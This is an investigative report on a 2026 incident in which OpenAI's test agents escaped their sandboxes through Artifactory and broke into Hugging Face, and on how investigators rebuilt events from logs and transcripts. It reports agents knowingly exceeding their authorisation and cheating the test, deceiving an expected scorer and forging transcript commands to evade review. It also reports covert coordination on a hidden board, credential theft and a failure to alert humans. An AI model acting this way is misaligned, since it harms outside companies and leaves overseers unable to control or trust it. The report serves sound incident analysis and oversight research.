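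Investigators should save the transcript and logs before interviewing a working agent, since further exchanges can lead it to change files or push earlier text out of the model's memory. Questioning a copy without access to tools is safer. Investigators should ask an open question about what happened before making any accusation, and keep the full exchange on file, including the prompts. They should also independently test any claim that something is impossible before acting on it, as Lemkin did by pressing the rollback button.

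## The Hugging Face breach, July 2026: two companies with half the evidence each

Jason Lemkin knew which agent had deleted his database because he was talking to it. By contrast, when Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its servers, it had a record of thousands of the agent's commands but did not know who was running it or why it had attacked. OpenAI was running the agents responsible and had their transcripts, but did not realise until July 20, a week after the attack ended, that they had broken into Hugging Face.

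### What Hugging Face recovered

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts pointed to a break-in. The intruder had uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the software used to process users' data. It then collected passwords and keys and spread into several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend.

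Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, dating from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13 (all times are UTC).

It could list so many because the agents had left logs on a service they took over as a base for the whole campaign, a public service for testing code run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of these logs while stopping the intrusion, matched the entries to individual commands, and compared them with the logs of Hugging Face's own servers. The agents' logs record what they attempted and Hugging Face's logs record what reached its servers, so each can be used to check the other. Hugging Face retrieved only part of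 the agents' logs, so 17,600 is a minimum.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day. The daily figures add up to 17,613, the exact total in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack.

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment, setting up a channel for commands |
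| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and the network |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying out data, securing further access, cleaning up |

The recovered logs begin on July 9, but for the first two days the agents were working from the outside machine and had not yet entered Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, dates the first leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 on July 11, and the first command that an agent ran there to 16:07. The last recovered action came 2.4 days after the leak. That agrees with Hugging Face's own estimate of roughly two and a half days inside its systems, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

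OpenAI's agents had already misused Hugging Face accounts before July 9. On May 26, agents doing unrelated work found six users' access tokens, which work like passwords, exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this with the July attack. A reconstruction based on the logs from Modal would not include the May incident, because the agents took over the Modal machine only in July.

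The last recovered action in the intrusion is from July 13, but METR found that the attack was already winding down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. Hugging Face could not see this from its own logs. Both companies credit Hugging Face with stopping the intrusion, but the drop in activity is poor evidence of how well its defences worked.

### Reading the logs with AI

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the logs. The agents rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from apparent decoys. The company reports that this took hours instead of days.

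Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands, because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Hugging Face ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The agents had split up and encrypted many of their commands, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of them.

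Another obstacle, according to SANS, a security training organisation, was that the events were full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that resembled malicious software. SANS treats this material as fake evidence created by the attacker. A simpler explanation is that the agents were taking a hacking test, so code that looked like an attack was part of their assignment. This may also explain some of the "decoy activity" that Hugging Face mentioned on July 16. An investigator who does not know an intruder's goal can easily mistake irrelevant material for deception.

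### What the logs could not tell Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, which had reduced their safeguards for a test. Hugging Face did not know this on July 16, and could suggest only that somebody had bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or was running a downloadable model that had none. Schneier argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, so a wrong guess at this stage could have done serious harm.

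Hugging Face could not count the attackers either. Its timeline refers to "the agent", probably because the commands came through one outside machine. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the case with METR, says 700 agents joined the attack.

The attackers' motive was harder still to establish. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He noted that every destructive request it made to a cloud service used a setting that simulates an action without carrying it out. But an intruder could use the same setting to find out quietly what a stolen password allows, so it is only weak evidence of why the agent avoided damage in those requests.

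By July 27 Hugging Face had offered a motive, saying it believed the agent had tried to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws, by stealing the solutions. OpenAI had already published much the same explanation and was contributing to Hugging Face's timeline, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The datasets that the agents opened are better evidence. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related test.

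### What OpenAI knew before the disclosure

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that for many tasks had no internet access. They could download software packages through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its own servers. In May, agents in training found that they could also leave files there. On May 12, one left a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note, and agents began using Artifactory as an unauthorised message board. By May 26, agents had worked out how to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet for them.

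OpenAI's staff saw signs of this at least twice before anything broke. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

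Late on July 4 the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, and it went down. The next day responders found an administrator account that no employee had created and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt Artifactory was running by 01:16 on July 6, without the old message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8 an agent reached the internet again, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

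OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Responders had identified the board on June 27, so if this is true, their finding never reached those leaders. The repairs addressed how agents had taken over Artifactory, but not why agents in separate sandboxes had been writing to one another. An investigator who had read the notes with that question in mind might have expected the agents to try again.

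### How the two records came together

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Its investigators also found that agents had been storing files in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1.

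Those files included credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 so that the credentials could be replaced, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response to the breach. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found two other items from OpenAI's inquiry, the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

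The replaced credentials are the weakest of these matches, because Hugging Face had also begun to replace credentials as a precaution, including some that the intruder may never have touched. If, to use invented figures, it had replaced one in ten of its users' credentials and OpenAI had sent a list of 14, one or two of those would already have been replaced even if the incidents were unrelated. OpenAI does not disclose how many credentials it sent, or whether the two replaced ones were among those already exposed on the internet, where any other intruder could have found them. Its report is suitably cautious and treats this match as making it "possible" that the incidents were the same.

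The storage account is stronger evidence. Its login details had also leaked, so two intruders could have found it separately, but it is unlikely that both would have used it for attacks in the same few days.

These two matches suggest that one intruder had been active in both companies' systems. They do not show that the intruder came from OpenAI, because an outsider who had broken into both companies could have left the same traces. The server's name does not rule out an outsider either, since one in control of Artifactory could have sent traffic through it. The evidence that the intruder came from OpenAI was in the company's internal records. Its investigators had linked the July 19 alert to an ExploitGym run, and the agents' transcripts later showed the agents planning and carrying out the attack on Hugging Face.

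In forensic terms, the shared items established the source of the attack, but establishing who had done what required the transcripts. Neither company could have completed this attribution alone. Hugging Face traced the attack to a machine and a storage account that belonged to other people. It also had the name of OpenAI's server, but OpenAI's report does not give the date when Hugging Face found or recognised it, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI alone. OpenAI had recorded the whole attack but began to investigate only when its agents set off an alarm in its own systems. If the agents had stopped on July 13, the two companies might have taken much longer to compare their evidence.

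### Conflicting dates

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, built a chronology from a video of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August. The chronology differs in places from the technical report, which gives exact times for most events.

| Event | Date in other accounts | Best date |
|---|---|---|
| An agent first writes a file to Artifactory | May 8 (Willison, from the talk) | April 20, 07:59 |
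| OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory | July 8 (OpenAI's online summary) | July 6, 01:16 |
| OpenAI first contacts Hugging Face | July 16 (Willison, from the talk) | July 17 |
| OpenAI connects the two incidents | July 19 or 20, depending on which step counts | July 20 |

Some of these differences come from summarizing. The July 8 entry in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary published alongside the technical report, records only that the rebuild was complete by then. Willison grouped OpenAI's first approach to Hugging Face with the announcement that prompted it. In an earlier note, Willison (2026) dated the start of the attack to "Thursday 8th", but that Thursday was July 9, which matches Hugging Face's logs.

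Times recorded by an agent need the same care. OpenAI's summary illustrates the first execution of commands at Hugging Face with a line from an agent's reasoning that gives the time as 17:24:54, but the technical report lists the first such command at 16:07. The agent was probably celebrating a later success, so its remark should not replace the earlier time.

### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI admitted its role on July 21, a day after making the connection, and described its findings as preliminary. Fortune (2026) reports that two days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the investigation was still under way. OpenAI added details to its statement on July 28 and 29, gave its talk in August and published the technical report on August 26.

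| Subject | Statement of July 21 | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The model that did most of the damage | "An even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol | A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (July 28), similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol (August 26) |
| Earlier warning signs | None mentioned | Message board from May and the July outage (talk); staff observations in May and June (technical report) |
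| Route to the internet | Agents exploited Artifactory, then moved between machines until they found one with internet access | Agents made Artifactory relay their requests |
| Discovery | OpenAI's security team found the activity internally | The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems; Hugging Face's reply revealed the connection |
| Purpose | To obtain the test's solutions | Many agents already had the required answer but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it |

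The correction about discovery matters most for judging OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI caught its agents attacking OpenAI itself, six days after they had left Hugging Face, and the technical report treats those later attacks as separate from the Hugging Face breach. But in July, OpenAI (2026) had written that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers. A reader would naturally conclude that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face.

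The same confusion may explain the first description of the route to the internet. Agents did move from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research systems, but the technical report places the main episode on July 19. The July 21 statement was probably written before investigators had separated the two sequences of events.

The changed description of the model helped OpenAI, because it meant that no forthcoming product had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said so on July 28. According to the technical report, a different internal model took part in the July 19 attack on OpenAI, and it belonged to the same family as Astra, the product OpenAI was about to release. The July 28 statement was accurate about the attack on Hugging Face, but it gave an incomplete picture of which models had behaved this way.

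Most of the other additions were unfavourable to OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe. The most damaging is the June 27 decision to let the test continue. Willison's chronology of the talk does not include that decision, but either he or OpenAI could have left it out.

### What outsiders confirmed, and what is still missing

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its understanding of what the agents had done in its own network and at Hugging Face, and of the effects on other companies. CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's lawyers. The technical report says CrowdStrike validated "key findings" but doesn't specify which, so readers can't tell whether it validated any particular date or claim.

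Other organizations confirmed narrower points more clearly. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and test the repairs. Modal confirmed that the agents had broken into a customer's program, not Modal's platform. Hugging Face confirmed the replaced credentials and the other shared items, and its logs support much of the sequence of events from July 9 to July 13. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour.

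None of these checks covers what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. OpenAI is the only source for that part of the account, and it has not explained why the on-call staff thought the June test could continue. The company says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the early signs.

OpenAI has also kept Organization 1 anonymous. In July it reported that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. Its technical report describes the use of Modal and Organization 1 in detail, but not the two accounts that the agents had only read. METR notes that OpenAI removed some figures from the outside investigators' report to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI promised to notify the services directly, so the owners of the affected accounts may have received more information,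 but the public cannot check whether the agents entered only four accounts during the incident.

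## Rebuilding the Hugging Face attack from agents' transcripts

OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their evidence and established that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, but not which agents had done what, in what order or why. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym test and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. To study how hundreds of them came to attack the same company, OpenAI let in three outsiders: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

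They worked at OpenAI's San Francisco offices for two days at the end of July and again on August 5–6 and 15–16. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they could study the agents' logs only there and stayed until ten each night. They spoke to nine of OpenAI's researchers but could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR calls this model HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model") and estimates that it ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, ran the rest.

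### Messages and transcripts

The agents' main message board was a folder in Artifactory. An agent posted a message by creating a directory there with the message as its name. The names began with "zz" so that they would appear at the top of the agents' usual tool, which listed the folder in reverse alphabetical order. Files were too long for a directory name, so agents cut them into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each one.

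More than a million of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of 5,855 files, which is why the entries came to only a little over 70,000 messages and files. METR puts the number of other messages at about 63,000, although its message categories add up to just over 70,000. With the files and the few thousand messages METR thinks it failed to classify, either count fits the published total.

The folder also held 18.8 million entries without the prefix. The team examined these with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they were not messages. Most were traces of agents trying to reach web pages or outside machines through Artifactory.

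The board showed what agents had told one another, but not what they had done in response. To find that out, the team needed the agents' transcripts, which included their full reasoning. There were about 1,300, and many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Nobody could read them all in six days, so the team used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol as analysis agents. In a typical search, Sol went through every transcript looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to warn a human. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated each from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote a summary. The team ran twelve of these searches on the full set and checked what it could by hand, but the analysis agents made errors that the team did not catch for some time.

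### Measuring what was missing

OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts at first and another 200 or so during the first visit. It had found them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as Hugging Face's web address and the flaws the agents had exploited. A search like this finds agents that were breaking in, but it can easily miss agents that did the planning or used terms nobody thought to search for, and nobody can tell from the results how many other transcripts exist.

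The team used the message board to find out. An agent had written each message, so they took 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent look for the transcript in which each one was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The analysis agent matched only three of these to any of the 285 transcripts. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and matched six.

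Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 48% for three out of 15, and about 16% to 68% for six. This interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample. The difference between the two searches shows that an investigator can miss a message's author even when the author's transcript is in the set, as Tesla missed a file that was on its servers.

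OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale. It sampled 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and found the senders of 25% of them. Its search had probably missed a few, so it estimated coverage at roughly 30%. By then, the investigators had written two versions of their report from data that lacked most of the relevant activity. They had warned in both that the data might be incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to work with a fuller set.

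For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and collected every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the name of the board's folder followed by "zz". This gave 1,196 transcripts. The rule is much better because an agent could hardly read or write on the board without leaving that text in its transcript, and outsiders can judge the rule without knowing how the attack worked. With the earlier set, the total was about 1,300 transcripts, and the team then traced a fresh sample of 100 messages.

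| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the command that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found a likely author, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the author, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found a likely author, but no command and no explanation | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably posted the message | 1 |
| Found no author | 1 |

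These rows add up to 101. METR's text gives six messages with a likely author but no matching command, while the table has seven, so METR probably counted one message twice.

One failure in 100 suggests that about 1% of messages came from agents outside the dataset, but the true share could be higher or lower. If the share is p, then

P(at most one failure) = (1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^100

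The first probability drops to 2.5% when p is about 5.4%, and the second drops to 2.5% when p is about 0.03%, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.03% to 5.4%. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a fair best estimate, but the sample alone does not rule out a figure slightly below 95%.

METR separately estimates that it had "a bit over 90%" of the activity itself. If an agent worked steadily for ten hours and its transcript breaks off after nine, all ten hours count towards the 95% figure because the agent is in the dataset, but only nine count towards the 90% figure. In the sample of 100 messages, the team identified a likely author for 99 and found 93 being written in the transcripts, which gives a 95% interval of about 86% to 97%.

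Some gaps came from resets, in which an agent's sandbox crashed and returned to an earlier state. The agent lost its recent memory along with that part of the transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about finding messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. Using a different method, METR estimated that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board, which fits the two cases in the sample. Other gaps came from transcripts that ended too soon.

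The test starts from messages on the main board, so it misses agents that only read the board and any communication through other channels. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory. METR found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets. The coverage is good enough to support general claims about how the agents behaved, but it could still miss an important event.

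### Timing the actions

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times in the time available, so the team looked for moments when an agent had been shown the current time, such as when it ran the command that displays the date or received a web page marked with the time.

To date an action between two such moments, the team assumed that every entry in the transcript took equally long. If the agent saw time t1 at entry n1 and time t2 at entry n2, the estimate for entry n is

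t = t1 + (t2 − t1) × (n − n1) / (n2 − n1)

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 260. Entry 220 is a third of the way between them, so the method dates it to 10:10. But if one command after entry 220 took 20 minutes, the other steps took only ten minutes in total, and entry 220 happened at about 10:03.

The team tested the method by hiding one known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. Nearly 300 were further out. The worst was off by about nine hours, but the fifth worst by only about 20 minutes.

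These results make the method look more accurate than it is, as METR acknowledges. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test mostly measured how well the team could date an action with a clock reading close by. Estimates near the start or end of a transcript, where the team sometimes had to extrapolate, could be off by hours. As a separate check, OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten clock readings were correct to within seconds, and the ten estimates to within a few minutes.

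That is accurate enough to put the main steps of the attack in order, because they were hours apart. METR dates the first leak of files from a Hugging Face server to around 04:40 on July 11 and the first command run there to around 16:00. OpenAI's technical report gives 04:38 and 16:07. The agreement is encouraging, but the sources are not fully independent, since METR took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines.

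The method is less suited to finding out which agent had an idea first. One search found an agent that had apparently tampered with a command's output before the message board existed. METR suspects that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the event wasn't tampering.

### From a cheat to an attack

In an ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and several of their ideas led them to Artifactory, where they noticed one another's activity.

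| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8, by 17:00 | Agents exchange messages through Artifactory on a first, smaller board |
| July 8, about 23:00 | An agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841 starts the main board with a request for ideas |
| July 9, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 finds a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asks for login details |
| July 10, about 09:40 | 38148c finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posts them |
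| July 11, about 04:40 | 38148c uploads a malicious dataset that extracts files from a server |
| July 11, about 16:00 | JAN183411 runs commands on a Hugging Face server |
| July 12, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same time |

Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. An agent called c03220 suggested that the test used a formula to generate every flag from public information, and another agent confirmed this by comparing the formula's output with a real flag. According to METR, the agents had a universal cheat within four hours.

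The agents did not simply submit the flags they had calculated, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks. The agents spent the following days trying to deceive the scorer they expected. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, because they thought the scorer would find the flag in its transcript.

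The agent that looks like the leader of the attack handed out a falling share of the assignments as the attack approached. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] and withholds the rest of its name. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a larger budget, took over that agent's notes on the morning of July 9, and handed out hundreds of assignments. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, calls it a significant coordinator and gives its share of all assignments as about 10%. That figure is METR's average, and METR's rough estimates for particular days fall from nearly 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, when the attack began in earnest.

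The transcripts point to agents other than PHASEONE[big], which an investigator who only counted assignments would probably have blamed. PHASEONE10841 prompted the search for credentials, and JAN183411 and an agent called LILY did much of the coordinating once the agents were inside. PHASEONE[big] joined in because it hoped that Hugging Face's machines might also run the programs that the agents had to break into. It appeared to lose interest after other agents found no sign of this.

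METR could reconstruct these connections because it traced messages to their readers as well as their authors. After 38148c made its malicious dataset work, an agent called CURRENT reproduced the method and posted it. A third agent, MARB051, read the post, reasoned that it mattered more than the project it was working on, and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. Hundreds of agents followed over the next hours. Hugging Face's logs could show the resulting uploads, but not that most of the agents responsible had copied the idea from one another.

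METR's figure of about 700 attackers uses a broad definition that includes any agent that did something clearly intended to help the attack, such as searching the internet for Hugging Face credentials. Some of these agents may have taken part only briefly. METR also reports that over 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack, and had been there for at least four hours before it started, took part. The overall rate of 700 out of 1,200, or about 58%, is lower partly because many agents had stopped before the attack started.

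All eleven agents that Sol had identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early on July 12. METR thinks an outside process probably killed the large group that stopped at about 01:30. Many agents stopped at once, and METR had not seen them discussing a time when many of their budgets would run out. But the investigators did not examine the ends of those transcripts, and they don't know what the process was.

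### Why the agents joined

The chains of thought are good evidence of motive here, because the agents wrote them before and during the attack and seem to have given little thought to misleading anyone who read them. The agents tried hard to alter the commands in their transcripts, but METR found none that tried to falsify its reasoning to fool the scorer. One agent wondered whether its reasoning was recorded at all.

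To study motive, METR had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined between about 08:00 and 09:00 on July 11, the busiest hour for new participants. The analysis agents tagged every reason each agent appeared to give.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs, from a private dataset | 89 |
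| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The table lists 367 tags for 100 agents, or nearly four each. The analysis agent added a tag when it found signs of a motive, whether or not that motive was decisive. By tag count, seeking information about the scorer was barely more common than seeking task solutions. The difference was clearer when METR asked for each agent's main motive. Around 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other runs. METR warns that these motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's record to learn how the scorer had treated it. The team had no time to inspect the tags in detail.

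The agents' actions support METR's reading. They already had a way to calculate every flag, so stolen solutions would have been of limited use unless those solutions also helped to satisfy the imagined scorer. Some agents also took considerable risks to learn about scoring, which they would be unlikely to do if they didn't want the information. They set up scripts, which METR calls trip-wires, to send a message to the board when the scorer opened the flag file. The agent that wrote the script would have finished by then, so it couldn't benefit from the result, and a faulty script might make it fail its task.

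But wanting information about the scorer does not explain why the agents were willing to break into another company. To explain that, the motive would have to be more common among agents that joined than among those that stayed out, and METR gives no figures for the second group. If, hypothetically, 95% of the agents that stayed out had also wanted the information, the tag would have a likelihood ratio of 97/95, or about 1.02, and would be almost useless for telling the two groups apart.

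METR suggests that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. This is plausible and fits PHASEONE10841's transcript, in which the agent concluded that its task was impossible and then asked the others for help. Testing it properly would require giving the same model solvable tasks under the same conditions, but HPIM had been deactivated, so the team could only compare runs that had already taken place.

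There is good evidence that many agents recognised they were exceeding their instructions. METR looked for this in random samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and often found it. One agent noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and another explained why it carried on: "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. The samples show that agents commonly recognised they were exceeding their instructions, but are too small to give a reliable rate.

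Ethical objections seldom stopped an agent, though one decided to keep out of the attack because it looked malicious. Another suggested on the board that they email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but an agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. In its reasoning, the proposer named the objector as 38148C. This was apparently the same agent that had found the stolen credentials and built the malicious dataset, so it was evidently willing to hack servers despite objecting to social engineering.

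METR also searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human. Of the ten results, only three to six were genuine, less than half a per cent of the transcripts, and none of those agents alerted anyone. Even if the search had missed three out of four cases, no more than about 2% of agents would have considered it in writing. An attempt to contact someone would have required a command, which is easier to find than a passing thought.

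The reasons these few agents gave suggest that their circumstances mattered too. One noticed "a massive real HF security breach artifact" but noted that there was no user to notify. Another decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Some agents reported problems to the message board, as though it were the proper authority. OpenAI had apparently given them no obvious way to reach a person, though METR found no sign that any of them had looked for one. The silence is therefore strong evidence that these agents did not warn anyone in these conditions, but weaker evidence of what they would do with a clearly marked reporting channel.

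### What changed with each visit

| Visit | Material | Effect on the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries, rising to 285 transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | The team drafted a report but was too unsure of the data to draw confident conclusions |
| August 5 and 6 | The same 285 transcripts and 1.2 million entries | It estimated times, decoded files, learned more about the agents' ethical reasoning, and found that most of the activity was missing |
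| August 15 and 16 | About 1,300 transcripts | It connected messages to their authors and readers, pieced together the group projects, and discovered that agents had forged some commands |

The team did not receive the full set of board entries until late on the last day of the first visit. On August 3 it sent OpenAI a proposal for much broader data, but OpenAI replied that this would take much more time and chose to continue with the existing set. The tracing test, and OpenAI's own repetition of it, showed how much was missing. If the team had relied on its general impression of the transcripts, it might have released a report based on less than a third of the activity.

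While transcripts were missing, the investigators kept seeing the word PHASEONE in messages and took it for a phase of some large project. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name, usually that of PHASEONE[big]. They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could trace a name to its run, and they found that each name usually belonged to one agent. Until then they could see that agents were handing out work but could not tell how sophisticated the organisation was. According to The Indian Express, Cotra said that the investigators learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on their last day in the offices.

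Wijk said that the agents' code words, such as "ResetNexus" and "poisoned", often confused the AI analysis as well. The investigators eventually became comfortable with this language, but by then they had little time left to use it.

METR's team could not read the logs outside the offices, so it had to leave some questions open while writing. Other agents had persuaded one agent, EARLY[big], to end its run early for a trip-wire experiment, although it still had a very large budget. The team found this late in the investigation and could not determine what the experiment revealed. Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to crash the program it was supposed to attack, tried to delay, and then reasoned that it should keep its word. METR added this story after leaving the offices and could not confirm that the agent crashed the program, though a transcript that OpenAI still holds may show whether it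 did.

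## How far the Hugging Face transcripts could be trusted

Even KAM1196A's transcript might not show whether it crashed the program, because KAM1196A was one of the agents that had learned to make a transcript display one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of forged entries in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. People who read transcripts normally assume that the computer ran the commands shown and that the results are genuine, but in this case they had to check.

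### Commands with impossible results

The forgeries METR found were small tests that an attentive reader could spot. In one transcript, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the command finished at once and returned "SPOOFTEST", which it could not have produced. Another agent, PHASEONE10841, ran a command that should have printed two words, but a word the agent had picked in advance appeared in front of them. A third agent ran a command that should have created a file, then found that the file did not exist.

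The forgeries became more thorough within two days. On July 9 the agents could only add false text in front of a genuine result, so an investigator could still read the genuine result. At about 02:00 on July 11 an agent found a way to hide it, and by about 08:30 another could make the computer run a different command. Agents posted these methods on the message board, where others tested and copied them.

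The agents never gained full control of the record. The commands an agent used to prepare a forgery appeared in its transcript, and so did every result it saw. A transcript with forged entries is therefore still a good record of what the model had read when it made its next decision, though a poor record of what the computer did. This means the forgeries do limited damage to METR's findings about motive, but they would be a bigger problem for an investigator who wanted to know exactly which files an agent had copied.

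### Why the first searches missed the forgeries

On their first visit, the investigators searched 10 to 30 transcripts for deception and attempts to avoid detection. On the second, they ran separate searches of all 285 transcripts they then had, including one for agents deceiving humans and one for agents evading automated security checks. They discovered the forgeries on the third visit, while following up an earlier deception search that had missed them. They then ran a new search for tampering.

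METR doesn't explain the earlier miss, but the wording of the searches was probably part of the reason. In the cases METR saw where agents reasoned about altering transcripts, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer, which the agents wrongly expected to check how they had obtained their flags. A search for agents deceiving people could easily miss these cases, as could a search for agents evading security checks, because the scorer was part of the test and not a security system. The missing transcripts probably contributed too, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the searching, had trouble following forgeries that ran in the background.

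The dedicated search also missed some, including PHASEONE10841, whose successful test the team knew about from other analysis, so 96 is a minimum. The number of agents interested in tampering is even less certain. One search found clear interest in at least 20% of agents. Earlier searches put the share at around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

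METR thought it unlikely that agents had used forgery on a large scale. It looked for subtler forgeries, and for agents that had forged many entries to achieve some further goal, and found neither. It also argued that the tests it saw were far cruder than a forgery that removes all evidence of itself, so if agents had managed one, it would have expected to find some intermediate attempts. It saw no messages on the board announcing one, though it did not search thoroughly.

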